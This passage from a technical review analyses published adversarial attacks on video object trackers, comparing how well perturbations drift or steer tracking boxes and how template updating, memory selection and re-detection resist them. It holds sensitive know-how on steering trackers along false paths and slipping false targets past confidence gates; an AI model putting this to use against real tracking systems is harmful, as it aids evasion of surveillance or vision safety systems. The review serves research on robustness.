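| Limits on growth | Small steps, few iterations, clipping and the reset | A stated maximum of 10, but no clipping of the carried part | A maximum noise level and an early stop once overlap is low |
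| Source of direction | Gradient of the score difference between two candidates | Gradient of the losses over many candidates, with false labels | Random trials, ranked by the overlap of the reported boxes |

If RTAA passes on its whole perturbation, it starts each frame from an accumulated sum, as SPARK does, but never resets it. The IoU attack's printed algorithm instead measures each new perturbation from the already altered starting image, so it passes on only the latest search result, which is itself dropped after the next frame. The maximum noise level may apply only to that result, in which case the total change can exceed it.

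The position of the stored noise could matter too. SPARK and RTAA add their perturbations to the search region, so the pattern moves with the box, whereas the IoU attack, as described, alters the frame. If the object moves across the picture, noise that affected it in one frame may cover mostly background in the next. This could be another reason carrying noise over helped the IoU attack so little, but Jia and colleagues didn't compare slow and fast objects.

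### Drift without a chosen destination

Neither attack is designed to steer the box toward a particular place. RTAA draws a new random false box in every iteration, so successive steps can pull in different directions. The IoU attack accepts any box whose overlap with the two clean boxes is low enough. It slightly favors pushing the box ahead of a moving object, but this depends on the object's movement rather than on a planned path. The reported measures wouldn't show whether either attack had steered the box by accident, because average overlap, precision and EAO all measure how far the box is from the real object. VOT2018's restarts would also interrupt any longer path.

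An attacker could adapt RTAA by replacing its random false box with one that advances along a chosen path. Its near-total drift doesn't guarantee that it would steer well, since SPARK also caused drift more reliably than it steered. The IoU attack would need a new score. Any box that doesn't touch the chosen position has zero overlap with it, so most trials would tie. Distance from the position would rank them, but the attacker would have about 21 queries to find noise that moves the box in one particular direction, whereas drift can go in almost any direction.

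## Steering with twelve directions computed in advance

SPARK, RTAA and the IoU attack all search for a perturbation, or for a correction to the last one, on every frame. Nakka and Salzmann do this work before the attack begins. They trained a generator network that takes the object's template and a direction and outputs a single perturbation. Adding this perturbation to any later search region pushes the tracker's box in that direction. The attacker prepares one perturbation for each of twelve directions and then only has to choose one for each frame.

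The generator takes 8 ms per perturbation, so all twelve take 96 ms, or about three frames of live video. After that, the attack takes almost no computation, because adding a stored perturbation to a crop doesn't require running a network. SPARK took about 156 ms per frame against a tracker with the same backbone, ResNet-50, though perhaps on slower hardware.

### How the generator learns a direction

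The attacker specifies the direction with a mask, an extra black-and-white layer stacked on the template's colour channels. The mask is 1 where the false box should appear and 0 elsewhere. For a push to the right, for example, the block of ones is right of the centre.

During training, the program takes a template and several search regions from the same video, each region centered on the real object. It adds the same perturbation to all of them, runs SiamRPN++ and adjusts the generator to lower a loss. Because one perturbation must work on many frames, the generator can't rely on the details of any single frame. Training needs gradients through the tracker's network, but the attack needs only the template and the last reported box.

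The loss has three parts. The first lowers the scores of the candidates that the tracker would normally rank highest and shrinks their boxes. The second, the shift loss, raises the score of one chosen anchor t:

L_shift = λ₃ · (−log p_t) + λ₄ · ‖r_t − r*‖₁.

Here p_t is the probability that anchor t contains the object, r_t holds the four corrections from the regression branch, and r* holds the corrections that would produce the false box. The third part of the loss keeps the perturbation faint, and no pixel value changes by more than 8 or 16.

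Nakka and Salzmann tested the first two parts separately and together in a drift attack on OTB100, with a bound of 8. The tracker's precision was 90.5% without an attack, 54.0% with only the first part, 52.7% with only the second (the shift loss), and 18.3% with both. Weakening the object and strengthening a rival candidate work much better together, which fits SPARK's use of the difference between two scores.

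For the targeted attack, the chosen anchor is 4 cells from the centre of a 25 by 25 response map, and the false box is 64 by 64 pixels in the crop. A square object is also about 64 pixels wide in the crop, whatever its size in the video, so a successful push barely changes the scale of the next crop.

### Combining pushes into a path

On each frame, the attacker finds the direction from the last reported box to the next position on the false path and adds the perturbation that pushes closest to that direction. If the twelve directions are evenly spaced, the chosen one is never more than 15 degrees from the direction needed.

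The length of the push is harder to control. At 8 crop pixels per cell, every push aims to move the box 32 crop pixels. In the original frame, that distance depends on the size of the object:

| Object size | Length of one push in the frame |
|---|---|
| 20 × 20 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 60 × 40 pixels | 25 pixels |
| 200 × 200 pixels | 101 pixels |

A path in these experiments may move only about 4 pixels per frame. If the attacker kept pushing the 60 by 40 box in the same direction, the box would be 250 pixels away after ten frames, while the path would have advanced only about 40. The attacker therefore has to push the box back whenever it overshoots.

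To illustrate the effect on path success, assume that the path is a slow, straight line, that every push has exactly its intended length and that the attacker pushes on every frame. The box then jumps back and forth across the path. It stays within the 20-pixel tolerance in all frames with pushes of 10 pixels, in about 80% of frames with pushes of 25 pixels and in only about 20% with pushes of 101 pixels. Real pushes can fall short, so these figures aren't predictions, and Nakka and Salzmann don't break their results down by object size. But computing a second set of twelve perturbations with shorter pushes would take only another 96 ms and might help considerably with large objects.

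### Results for two kinds of path

Nakka and Salzmann tested two kinds of false path on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, using a bound of 16. The first moves 3 pixels on each axis in every frame, always in the same diagonal direction. The second is the object's true path shifted by a constant 80 pixels on each axis. They ran each kind in all four diagonal directions, and the table gives the averages.

| Videos | Original precision | Path success, constant direction | Path success, fixed offset |
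|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 91% | 53.7% | 45.6% |
| VOT2018 | 72.8% | 69.2% | 56.2% |
| UAV123 | 81.3% | 45.2% | 39.9% |

The paper's text gives 30.9% for the fixed offset on UAV123, but the four results in its table average 39.9%, so 30.9% is probably a typo.

The offset path was harder to impose on all three datasets. One likely reason is that the real object stays in the search region. When the tracker's box is 80 pixels off on both axes, most of a 60-by-40-pixel object is still in one corner of the region. With a constant direction, a stationary object of this size would be completely outside the region after about 40 frames. The offset path also turns whenever the object turns.

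The offset path, however, gives a cleaner measure of steering. It always lies about 113 pixels from the object's centre, so a tracker that follows its object correctly never counts as steered. The constant path starts at the object but is more than 20 pixels from a stationary object after five frames. Both paths should therefore produce far fewer accidental successes than SPARK's random paths.

With the same bound of 16, the drift attack lowered the tracker's precision on OTB100 from 91% to 8.0%, a loss of 91% of the original precision, but steering kept the box on the chosen path in only about half of the frames. On UAV123, the drift attack lowered precision by 83%, to 13.9%, while path success was 45.2% and 39.9%. The gap between drift and steering is as clear as in SPARK's results, even though the two methods find their perturbations in very different ways. Nakka and Salzmann don't report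 the average size of the perturbations, so we can't tell whether steering also used more of the permitted change.

The constant-direction results have a problem because, over an average OTB100 video, the path would travel about 1,770 pixels on each axis and leave the picture long before the end. Nakka and Salzmann don't explain what happens then. If the path stops in a corner, the task becomes easy, because SiamRPN++ normally keeps its boxes inside the picture and a push towards the corner would hold the box there. If the path continues outside the picture, the tracker can't follow it.

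### Reusing the perturbations on other videos and trackers

In *Universal, Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Visual Object Trackers* (2022), Nakka and Salzmann report that the generator produces almost the same perturbation whatever template it receives. The earlier VOT2018 results had suggested this, because the perturbation made from the first template kept working even though the benchmark gives the tracker a new template after every restart.

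Pictures of the perturbations suggest why. The drift attack puts a faint, object-like patch at the chosen position, and the directional perturbations also concentrate around the false box. The tracker apparently matches this patch to many different objects. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* (2021) also reports that universal perturbations can enable targeted attacks on Siamese trackers.

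For the new tests, Nakka and Salzmann made all twelve perturbations from the template of OTB100's first video and used them on every other video. They trained the generator on the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++ but attacked other trackers. Two of these, SiamBAN and SiamCAR, predict boxes directly instead of adjusting anchors. The bound is again 16, and the table gives path success for a constant direction, then for a fixed offset.

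| Videos | SiamRPN++, MobileNet | SiamBAN | SiamCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 52.1%; 54.4% | 34.5%; 25.7% | 34.0%; 29.5% |
| VOT2018 | 74.5%; 51.5% | 67.2%; 45.5% | 66.1%; 50.1% |
| UAV123 | 47.6%; 40.1% | 32.5%; 29.5% | 39.7%; 29.7% |
| LaSOT | 76.8%; 48.9% | 68.9%; 39.5% | 74.7%; 23.2% |

SPARK's path success was 6% to 7% when the perturbations came from another network, about what a tracker scores by chance. The results here are much better, and chance can't explain the offset figures, because path success along the offset path fell to between 0.7% and 1.7% when Nakka and Salzmann set one weight in the generator's loss a thousand times too high. However, SPARK's perturbations were probably much fainter, and a strong patch that looks like an object should transfer more easily than a faint pattern fitted to one frame.

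The picture's edge may also have affected the LaSOT results. LaSOT videos average about 2,500 frames, so a constant path would spend most of each video beyond the edge or stuck there. Yet all three trackers followed this path more often on LaSOT than on any other dataset, which would make sense if the path stopped in a corner. The first paper's result on long videos, 35.3% on VOT2018-LT, doesn't fit this explanation, although the tracker in that test could search again after losing its object.

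Nakka and Salzmann also varied the number of directions, using the offset path and OTB100:

| Directions | SiamRPN++, MobileNet | SiamBAN | SiamCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27.3% | 15.5% | 17.3% |
| 8 | 30.8% | 18.1% | 18.6% |
| 12 | 54.4% | 25.7% | 29.5% |
| 23 | 39.3% | 25.6% | 26.6% |

They conclude that success rises up to 12 directions and then levels off or falls slightly, but the MobileNet tracker's fall from 54.4% to 39.3% is large. More accurate directions can't explain the pattern. If the directions are evenly spaced, going from 8 to 12 reduces the largest error only from 22.5 to 15 degrees, but success nearly doubles. Using 23 directions should be more accurate still, yet success doesn't rise further. Perhaps some perturbations work better than others, in which case the higher success with 12 directions may be partly luck.

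### How fast a false path can run

A false path can't move faster than the attacker can push the box. The absolute limit is the distance from the centre of the response map to its edge, which is 12 cells, or 96 pixels in the crop, about one and a half times the width of a square object. The practical limit is lower because the tracker favours small movements, a preference that *GlobalTrack* describes as typical of existing trackers.

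To measure how distance affects their drift attack, Nakka and Salzmann trained generators to activate anchors at different distances from the centre, with a bound of 8. The table combines the original tests on the ResNet-50 tracker with the later tests, which used perturbations from that tracker to attack MobileNet or SiamBAN. Distance 0 means an attack without the shift loss.

| Distance in cells | Precision on OTB100, ResNet-50 | Restarts on VOT2018, ResNet-50 | Precision on OTB100, MobileNet | Precision on OTB100, SiamBAN |
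|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% | 330 | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 1,180 | 33.2% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 1,524 | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| 6 | 17.5% | 1,552 | 33.0% | 40.9% |
| 8 | 19.6% | 1,563 | 32.3% | 48.9% |
| 10 | 28.7% | 1,189 | 42.7% | 51.0% |

On the ResNet-50 tracker, the attack worked about equally well at distances of 4 to 8 cells and was weaker at 10. Nakka and Salzmann attribute the decline to the window the tracker uses to re-rank its candidates. This is plausible because the false box still fits inside the search region at 10 cells.

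A rough calculation shows how strongly such a window can favour the centre. Suppose the real object is in the centre and the tracker's final score is 60% raw score and 40% window. With a cosine window across 25 cells, the window's value is 1 at the centre, 0.75 at 4 cells, 0.25 at 8 and 0.07 at 10. To win, the false candidate's raw score must exceed the object's by 0.17 at 4 cells, 0.50 at 8 and 0.62 at 10. At 10 cells, this is possible only if the attack has also pushed the object's raw score below 0.38.

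The restarts suggest that pushes of 8 cells already fail or fall short more often than pushes of 4 cells. If every push moved the box the full distance, it would take two or three pushes of 4 cells to move it completely off a square object, or one or two of 8 cells. The tracker should then fail noticeably sooner with the longer pushes, but the number of restarts hardly changed. At 4 cells, the tracker restarted about once every 14 frames. VOT2018 waits five frames before each restart, so losing the object took about nine frames on average, and many pushes must have failed or fallen short.

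For the 60 by 40 object, 8 cells correspond to about 50 pixels per frame and 4 cells to about 25. The twelve stored perturbations are limited to about 25 pixels per frame, and their average speed will be lower because some pushes fail. Four cells may also be the better choice on an unfamiliar tracker. Longer pushes transferred much less reliably to SiamBAN, whose precision was 48.9% at 8 cells and 25.2% at 4.

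The constant path in the steering tests moves 4.2 pixels per frame, well below these limits for all but the smallest objects, so its speed can't explain most of the missed frames. The limits matter more when the path jumps suddenly or the tracker has returned to the real object. If each push moves the tracker 25 pixels, it needs at least five frames to get back to a path 113 pixels away.

### A path that reverses the object's last step

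*Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking* (Liang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) also uses a generator, but attempted only one kind of path. The attack takes about 10 ms per image and, unlike SPARK and the directional attack, changes the template as well as the search region. The generator learns to make the features of both resemble those of the same reference image, in which random noise replaces the object. Because the template and search region then have similar features, the tracker should find a match on the false path.

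Liang and colleagues tested this on SiamFC. They report that the box was within 20 pixels of the false path in 41% of frames on OTB2013, an earlier and smaller version of OTB100, and 42% on OTB100. They call their path the most difficult case because it runs opposite to the object's movement. Their formula, however, gives

p_t = 2c_{t−1} − c_t,

where c_t is the object's true position. This reverses only the object's latest step. If the object moves from 100 to 106 on the horizontal axis, the false position is 94, just 12 pixels from the object. The path is always exactly twice the length of the last step away.

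A tracker that follows the object perfectly would therefore count as a success for the attack whenever the object moves 10 pixels or less between frames, as is usual in ordinary video. SiamFC's precision on the clean OTB100 videos was 71%, so the unattacked tracker might well have scored higher on the false path than the 42% it scored under attack. If the formula is a misprint and the experiment mirrored the whole path around its starting point, the 42% would be much better evidence of steering. Liang and colleagues' description fits this second reading better, but they don't report how the unattacked tracker scores on the false path.

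The paper also reports a "40% drop rate" for the targeted attack, which is easy to mistake for a success rate. The drop rate compares the clean tracker's precision on the true path (71%) with the attacked tracker's precision on the false path (42%). A better attack would raise the second number and so make the "drop" smaller.

### Why the path rates don't give a ranking

The directional attack's 53.7% on OTB100 is much higher than the 23.8% that Guo and colleagues reported for SPARK on a ResNet-50 tracker, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which attack steers better.

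SPARK's random paths typically stay much closer to their starting point than Nakka and Salzmann's constant-direction paths. The perturbations may differ even more in size. SPARK changed each pixel value by 1.70 on average against ResNet-50, while the directional attack could change any value by up to 16 and has no published average. With larger steps, SPARK reached 40.0%. The two studies' ResNet-50 trackers also differed slightly, since their precision without an attack was 87.8% in one and 91% in the other.

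A fair test would run both attacks on the same tracker, along the same paths and with the same maximum bound, and would report the MAP. The offset path would suit this test well because neither attack could gain much from a tracker that stayed on its object.

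## Trackers that update their template while under attack

The attacks described so far steered only trackers that keep the template from the first frame. In most of those tests the attacker left that frame clean, so the tracker always had a correct model of its object and could recover if the object came back into its search region. Many other trackers update their model during the video because objects turn, change shape and move in and out of shadow.

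Updating the template during an attack could help or hurt the tracker, depending on whether its box is still on the object. If it is, each update puts the object's perturbed appearance into the template, which should make similar perturbations less effective. Once the box has left the object, each update puts something else into the template, and the resulting error could persist after the attack ends.

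### What the tracker learns from its own boxes

DSiam, the dynamic Siamese network, keeps the first template but adjusts its features to match the object's latest appearance. After each frame it looks for a filter V that minimises

‖V ∗ φ(z) − φ(z_{t−1})‖² + λ‖V‖²,

where z is the first template, z_{t−1} the crop at the last reported box, φ the shared network and ∗ convolution. The second term penalises large values in the filter, so that V doesn't fit every detail of a single crop. The tracker then searches the next frame for V ∗ φ(z) instead of φ(z). DSiam learns a similar filter to suppress the background in the search region. Because V always starts from the first template, the clean image never disappears from the model. But if the last box was on a piece of road, V makes the template look more like road.

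RT-MDNet uses a classifier instead of a template to label many candidate boxes in each frame as object or background. During the video, it retrains the classifier on examples of both from earlier frames, which it labels using its own reported boxes. If a reported box wrongly lands on the road, for example, the tracker can learn to classify the road as the object and, if the real object is nearby, the object as background. DiMP also learns to separate the object from its surroundings, but it uses a filter that it refines during the video.

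Other trackers try to keep bad examples out. STARK and MixFormer, which use transformer networks, keep the first template and add a second, more recent one, which they replace only when a confidence score indicates that the new crop shows the object. SAM 2, a segmentation model from Meta, marks the object's pixels instead of drawing a box. It stores features from recent frames in a memory bank and uses them to find the object in the current frame, as *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) describes. Several trackers built on SAM 2 add rules for choosing which memories to keep.

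### Harder to steer, no harder to throw off

Guo and colleagues built DSiam versions of their three SiamRPN++ trackers and attacked them on OTB100, using SPARK perturbations computed on the plain versions.

| Backbone | Updating | Original precision | Precision drop (points) | Precision left | Path success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | 85.3% | 78.9 | 6.4% | 74.6% |
| AlexNet | DSiam | 86.6% | 78.5 | 8.1% | 65.9% |
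| MobileNetV2 | No | 86.4% | 54.1 | 32.3% | 51.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | DSiam | 87.8% | 56.8 | 31.0% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50 | No | 87.8% | 29.8 | 58.0% | 23.8% |
| ResNet-50 | DSiam | 90.3% | 37.1 | 53.2% | 20.4% |

Updating the template reduced the attacker's path success rate by 12% to 14% of its original value on all three backbones, but it didn't prevent drift. The AlexNet and MobileNetV2 trackers ended up within two points of their results without updating, and the ResNet-50 tracker did worse.

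Guo and colleagues discuss only the drift results. They say that precision drops more than it does for the plain trackers, and they attribute this to attacked frames corrupting the tracking models. With AlexNet, however, the drop is 0.4 points smaller than for the plain tracker. The other two drops are larger partly because DSiam tracks better on clean video and so has more precision to lose. With ResNet-50, the drop is 7.3 points larger, and the better starting point accounts for 2.5 of those points. The remaining 4.8 points are the experiment's best evidence that updating made a tracker learn the wrong object. The effect is probably clearest there because the plain ResNet-50 tracker still finds its object in 58% of frames under attack, so bad updates can lower precision further.

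The lower path success, which the paper doesn't discuss, has at least two plausible explanations. One is that SPARK raised the false position's score against the first-frame template while the tracker was using an adjusted one. Replacing the template with a detector's guess had lowered path success on AlexNet to 50.6%, so a smaller mismatch might well lower it to 65.9%. In that case, updating protects the tracker only against attackers who don't update their own copy of the template. An attacker who knows the network and the reported boxes could compute V for each frame and attack the adjusted template, but Guo and colleagues don't report such a test.

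The other explanation is that the tracker gets stuck on the background. Suppose the box is on the false path, over a patch of grass. DSiam adjusts the template towards that patch. In the next frame, the path has moved on by up to 10 pixels but the patch has not, so the updated template pulls the box back, away from the path. This does not weaken a drift attack, because a box stuck on the grass is still off the object. Bad updates could therefore explain both the weaker steering and the greater drift on ResNet-50.

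### RT-MDNet under RTAA

When Jia and colleagues designed RTAA's tests, they wanted the attacked frames to spoil the retraining of RT-MDNet's classifier, but noted that fresh examples might help it resist. They attacked each frame before RT-MDNet reported its box and updated, so the classifier learned from perturbed images throughout. For comparison, they attacked DaSiamRPN, which doesn't update.

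| Measure | DaSiamRPN, clean → attacked | RT-MDNet, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| VOT2018, EAO | 0.380 → 0.097 | 0.176 → 0.076 |
| VOT2018, failures per 100 frames | 0.272 → 1.447 | 0.567 → 1.611 |
| VOT2016, EAO | 0.439 → 0.078 | 0.370 → 0.128 |
| VOT2016, failures per 100 frames | 0.224 → 1.613 | 0.196 → 0.928 |
| OTB100, average overlap | 0.655 → 0.050 | 0.643 → 0.131 |

RT-MDNet lost 56.8% of its EAO on VOT2018, compared with 74.5% for DaSiamRPN. The smaller loss mostly reflects RT-MDNet's low starting EAO rather than a benefit from updating. RT-MDNet was much weaker than DaSiamRPN on this dataset before the attack, and afterwards it still had the lower EAO and the higher failure rate.

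The other datasets are more favourable to RT-MDNet. On VOT2016 and OTB100, it was slightly worse than DaSiamRPN by EAO and overlap on clean video but clearly better under attack. On UAV123, the attack reduced RT-MDNet's precision by 83.0% and DaSiamRPN's by 94.3%. The OTB100 and UAV123 results matter most for this question because the effects of harmful updates can build up until the end of the video, whereas each restart on the VOT benchmarks can let the tracker begin again with a clean model.

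RT-MDNet held up better under attack than DaSiamRPN, but we can't conclude that updating is the reason. Jia and colleagues attribute the result to RT-MDNet's lack of a regression branch, since attacking that branch did more damage to DaSiamRPN than attacking its classification branch. Running RT-MDNet with its updates switched off would have separated the two explanations, but they don't report that test.

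The random-noise tests provide little evidence that RT-MDNet learned to cope with altered images in general. Noise reduced its EAO by less than DaSiamRPN's on VOT2018 (22% versus 41%) but by more on VOT2016 (36% versus 23%).

### DiMP under the IoU attack

DiMP was more robust than RT-MDNet, though it was tested against a weaker attack. Jia and colleagues ran the IoU attack, which uses only the boxes the tracker reports, on both DiMP and SiamRPN++.

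| Measure | SiamRPN++: clean, noise, attack | DiMP: clean, noise, attack |
|---|---|---|
| VOT2018, EAO | 0.413, 0.301, 0.129 | 0.427, 0.363, 0.248 |
| VOT2018, failures | 51, 78, 250 | 31, 43, 85 |
| VOT2019, EAO | 0.287, 0.220, 0.124 | 0.332, 0.284, 0.195 |
| OTB100, precision | 90.5%, 81.8%, 64.4% | 86.9%, 86.0%, 79.1% |

The attack reduced DiMP's EAO on VOT2018 by 41.9% and SiamRPN++'s by 68.8%. The two trackers had similar scores before the attack, so this comparison is fairer than the one with RT-MDNet. The attack also needed more queries per frame on DiMP (31.4) than on SiamRPN++ (21.2).

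DiMP's boxes became less accurate on VOT2018, where their average overlap with the object during successful tracking fell by 12%, twice as much as for SiamRPN++. DiMP may have been learning from slightly misplaced boxes, but the restarts could also explain the difference. SiamRPN++ lost its object 250 times and was given a perfect new box after each loss, while DiMP continued from its existing box.

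DiMP was also less sensitive to random noise, which lowered its precision on OTB100 by 0.9 points and that of SiamRPN++ by 8.7. Updating on noisy frames may have helped DiMP adjust, but it may equally have been more robust from the start, since it also differs from SiamRPN++ in its training and in how it finds boxes. The paper reports no results for DiMP or RT-MDNet with updates switched off.

DiMP's advantage disappeared in long videos. On OTB100, the attack reduced DiMP's precision by 9% and SiamRPN++'s by 29%. On VOT2018-LT, whose videos average 4,200 frames, about seven times as long as OTB100's, it reduced DiMP's F-score by 27.3% and SiamRPN++'s by 27.5%. We would expect this if bad updates slowly accumulated. However, objects in VOT2018-LT often leave the picture, which neither tracker handles well, and the F-score also depends on the tracker's confidence scores. The result therefore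 doesn't establish that updating caused the damage, though it is a reason to test updating on long videos.

Carrying the perturbation over from frame to frame also helped the attack more against DiMP. On VOT2016, it increased the attack's effect on EAO by 25%, compared with about 3% for SiamRPN++. DiMP may have been learning from a recurring pattern, or a good starting point may matter more when the search is difficult.

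### Can a confidence score keep the false object out?

A confidence threshold for template updates should protect a tracker whose confidence drops when it loses the object. If the tracker accepts a new template only when its confidence exceeds 0.5, a drift attack that leaves every candidate's score below 0.4 can't change the template. When the attack stops, the tracker still has a clean template and can follow the object again if the object is in view.

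A targeted attack is more dangerous because it has to make the false position score well. In the earlier SPARK example, the false candidate scored 0.55 and the object 0.40, so the false candidate would pass a gate set at 0.5 if the gate used the same score. SPARK only needs the false candidate to outscore the object, so it could also succeed with 0.35 against 0.30, and the false candidate would then fail the gate. But SPARK's objective keeps rewarding a larger lead, which pushes the false score higher. Some trackers compute confidence with a separate part of the network. An attacker with access to gradients could add that output to the objective, though it isn't clear how much more perturbation this would take.

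*Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on SAM 2 that looks for parts of the scene the tracker might confuse with the object. It then lowers the object's score and raises the scores of those parts. The attack is untargeted, but it builds up a false candidate as a targeted attack would. It computes one perturbation for the whole video in advance, so it isn't an online attack. It changes no pixel value by more than 8.

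The defence gave each stored memory a weight between 0.75 and 1.25, based on the model's confidence when it stored that memory. The tests used 104 clips of 100 frames, with the attack recomputed against the defended model. "Quality" in the table is close to average overlap.

| Frames attacked | Confidence weighting | Quality | Mask entirely off the object | No object reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
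| None | No | 0.836 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| All | No | 0.420 | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| All | Yes | 0.476 | 9.5% | 10.3% |
| First only | No | 0.076 | 9.3% | 65.7% |
| First only | Yes | 0.101 | 10.6% | 60.2% |

When the attack altered every frame, the weighting recovered only 13% of the lost quality. It reduced the number of frames with no reported object by about a third, but the number with the mask on something else by only an eighth. When the attack altered just the first frame, the mask was on something else slightly more often with the weighting than without it. Confidence is evidently a better sign of whether the model has found anything than of whether it has found the right thing, and a targeted attack would exploit that weakness. A strict gate might do better, because this defence never discards a memory and only makes the most trusted one count 1.67 times as much as the least trusted.

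Another of their experiments shows that a consistent false candidate is especially harmful. The tracker's mask missed the object entirely in 2.5% of frames when the attack promoted all false candidates equally, and in 10.8% when it favoured those that had kept appearing over time. A false path also gives the tracker a single persistent false candidate, although that candidate moves.

### Trackers that choose their memories

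Gebremedhin and colleagues also attacked trackers with more selective memories. SAMURAI uses the object's motion to select which frames to store, DAM4SAM prioritises memories that help distinguish the object from lookalikes, and SAM2Long maintains several possible interpretations of the video at once. When every frame was attacked, DAM4SAM and SAM2Long were slightly more resistant than the others, and SAMURAI was the most affected.

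In *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) tested the same three trackers with a different attack, which uses one perturbation for all videos and is designed to erase the object from the tracker's memory. They scored the predicted masks from 0 to 100 on how well they matched the object's area and outline. When the user marked the object with a mask, plain SAM 2.1 scored 89.0 on clean video and 12.1 under attack.

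| Memory under attack | Score, object marked with a mask | Score, object marked with a box |
|---|---|---|
| SAMURAI | 20.7 | 9.0 |
| DAM4SAM | 15.8 | 14.1 |
| SAM2Long | 15.9 | 11.5 |
| 75% of later memories dropped at random | 18.2 | 12.7 |

SAMURAI was the best of the three when tracking started from a mask and the worst when it started from a box. This probably explains its poor result in the other study, whose tracking tests started from a box. The last row shows that, with either start, randomly discarding three quarters of the later memories worked better than two of the three selection methods. If those methods kept corrupted memories out, they should have done better than random discarding. With almost every frame under attack, there may be few good memories to choose from.

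Both studies usually alter the first frame too, whereas SPARK leaves it clean. In a separate test on SAM 3, the successor to SAM 2, Shen and colleagues attacked only the later frames. The score fell from 92.2 to 9.6, compared with 8.4 when they attacked every frame. So a clean first frame in memory offers little protection while the attack continues.

### What remains after the attack stops

None of the tests on DSiam, RT-MDNet and DiMP stopped the attack partway through to see whether the tracker recovered. The attacks on SAM 2's first frame come closest, because every later frame is clean. *Vanish into Thin Air* argues that altering a single frame is ineffective against SAM 2, since memories of other frames still guide it. But when Gebremedhin and colleagues attacked the first frame, quality fell to 0.076, and the tracker mostly failed to find the object again in the clean frames that followed.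 SAM 2 keeps its memory of the first frame permanently, so it can't replace the corrupted one.

Corrupted memories of later frames should not last as long. *See No Evil* (2025), which covers trackers that follow several objects at once, points out that a corrupted entry in a history of T frames affects the next T − 1 frames and then drops out. With a history of 30 frames, that is about one second of video at 30 frames per second. But if the tracker is following the wrong object by then, it has filled the history with new wrong entries, so the error continues without the original one. If a tracker considers replacing its second template only every 200 frames, an attacker has few chances to get a false one accepted, but a false one stays for at least 6.7 seconds.

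Recovery also depends on whether the attack targeted the memory. Shen and colleagues found that earlier attacks could blank out the mask in the first frame and still leave a faint trace of the object in the stored features, enough for the model to pick it up again later. When they retrained the attack from *Vanish into Thin Air* on SAM 3 and marked the object with a mask, the tracking score fell by at least half in 36% of the frames the model had previously handled well. Their own attack, which alters the stored features directly, did this in 89%. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) reports similar damage in MeMOTR, a multi-object tracker with a long-term memory, where an attack made the stored descriptions of different objects almost indistinguishable.

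SPARK and the IoU attack weren't designed to corrupt what a tracker learns, so their results on DSiam and DiMP may make updating look safer than it is. A targeted attack might be able to get a false template past the gate in STARK or MixFormer and then use it to steer the tracker, but this is still an inference. SPARK's perturbation might help because it moves with the search region, so a template taken from the false path would contain part of a pattern that appears again in the next frame, even as the background changes. However, DSiam could also learn that pattern on every frame, and it became harder to steer.

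## Trackers that search again after losing the object

When an attack stops, even a tracker with a clean template can find its object only if the object is still inside the search region. A false path can move the region off the object in a fraction of a second. Some trackers search a wider area after losing the object (re-detection). But they usually start that search only when their confidence score falls, and an attack that creates a convincing false target can keep that score high.

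### How long a plain tracker can still see the object

The tracker's search region is 255 pixels wide and moves with its box. If the object stands still while an attack moves the box sideways, the object's centre leaves the region once the box is more than 127.5 crop pixels away. Nakka and Salzmann's directional perturbations are designed to move the box by 32 crop pixels per push. At that speed, the object's centre is outside after four frames, at a distance of 128 pixels. On a path that moves 10 crop pixels per frame, it is outside after thirteen.

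A square object is about 64 pixels wide in the crop, so its last edge leaves it slightly later, after five frames on the fast path and sixteen on the slow one. If the attack stops after that, the tracker's crop contains no part of the object.

SPARK's random paths take much longer to get this far. For the 60 by 40 object, the region extends about 100 pixels of the original frame in each direction, and a path with random steps of 1 to 10 pixels would typically need about 260 frames to cover that distance. Nakka and Salzmann's path stays 80 pixels from the object on each axis, so the object's centre never leaves the region. A tracker on either path might recover soon after the attack stopped.

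The cosine window makes this less certain. If the final score is again 60% raw score and 40% window, an object near the edge with a raw score of 0.95 gets a final score of about 0.57. A patch of background in the middle of the region gets a higher final score if its raw score is above 0.28.

Once the object is outside the region, a plain tracker can recover only by chance. *Exploring 3 R's of Long-term Tracking* (Karthik, Moudgil and Gandhi, 2019) studied such recoveries in long videos without an attack. Sometimes the box freezes on the background until the object happens to pass through it, and sometimes the tracker follows a different object until that object meets the real one. In 16 videos with such distractors, SiamRPN followed a wrong object in 15% of frames and returned to the right one this way about five times per video. Its score fell from 43.8 to 25.2 when it got no credit for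 anything after the first of these recoveries, so much of its apparent ability to recover was luck.

### How re-detection works

Lukežič, Čehovin Zajc and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Evaluation Methodology for Long-Term Visual Object Tracking*, require two things of a re-detecting tracker: it must notice that it has lost the object, and it must have an explicit way to look for it again. DaSiamRPN, as *Distractor-aware Siamese Networks for Visual Object Tracking* (2018) describes it, does this with two thresholds:

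1. While the best candidate scores at least 0.8, the tracker uses the normal search region of 255 by 255 pixels.
2. When the score falls below 0.8, the tracker assumes that it has lost the object and widens the region to 767 by 767.
3. When a candidate in the wide region scores above 0.95, the tracker accepts it as the object and returns to the normal region.

The gap between the thresholds stops the tracker from returning to local search after a doubtful match. On UAV20L, a set of 20 long drone videos, this addition raised DaSiamRPN's average overlap from 0.498 to 0.617.

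The wider region still doesn't cover the whole frame. For the 60 by 40 object, it spans about 600 by 600 pixels of the original frame. If a false path moves the tracker's box by 32 crop pixels per frame, the centre of a stationary object falls outside this region after 12 frames. At 10 crop pixels per frame, this takes 39 frames. If the attack lasts longer than that, a single wide search around the last box may miss the object.

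This scheme depends on the score being low when the tracker is wrong, which isn't always true even on clean video. *Distractor-aware Siamese Networks for Visual Object Tracking* reports that plain SiamRPN can keep a high score after its object has left the picture, and presents DaSiamRPN's training on lookalikes as the remedy. According to *SiamFC++* (2019), SiamRPN++ can give very high scores to the wrong object nearby. Some trackers are also slower to react. The one in *Tracking by Joint Local and Global Search* (2021) widens its search only after the score has stayed low for several consecutive frames, which avoids false alarms but gives an attack more time to steer the tracker along a false path.

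### A false target with a high score

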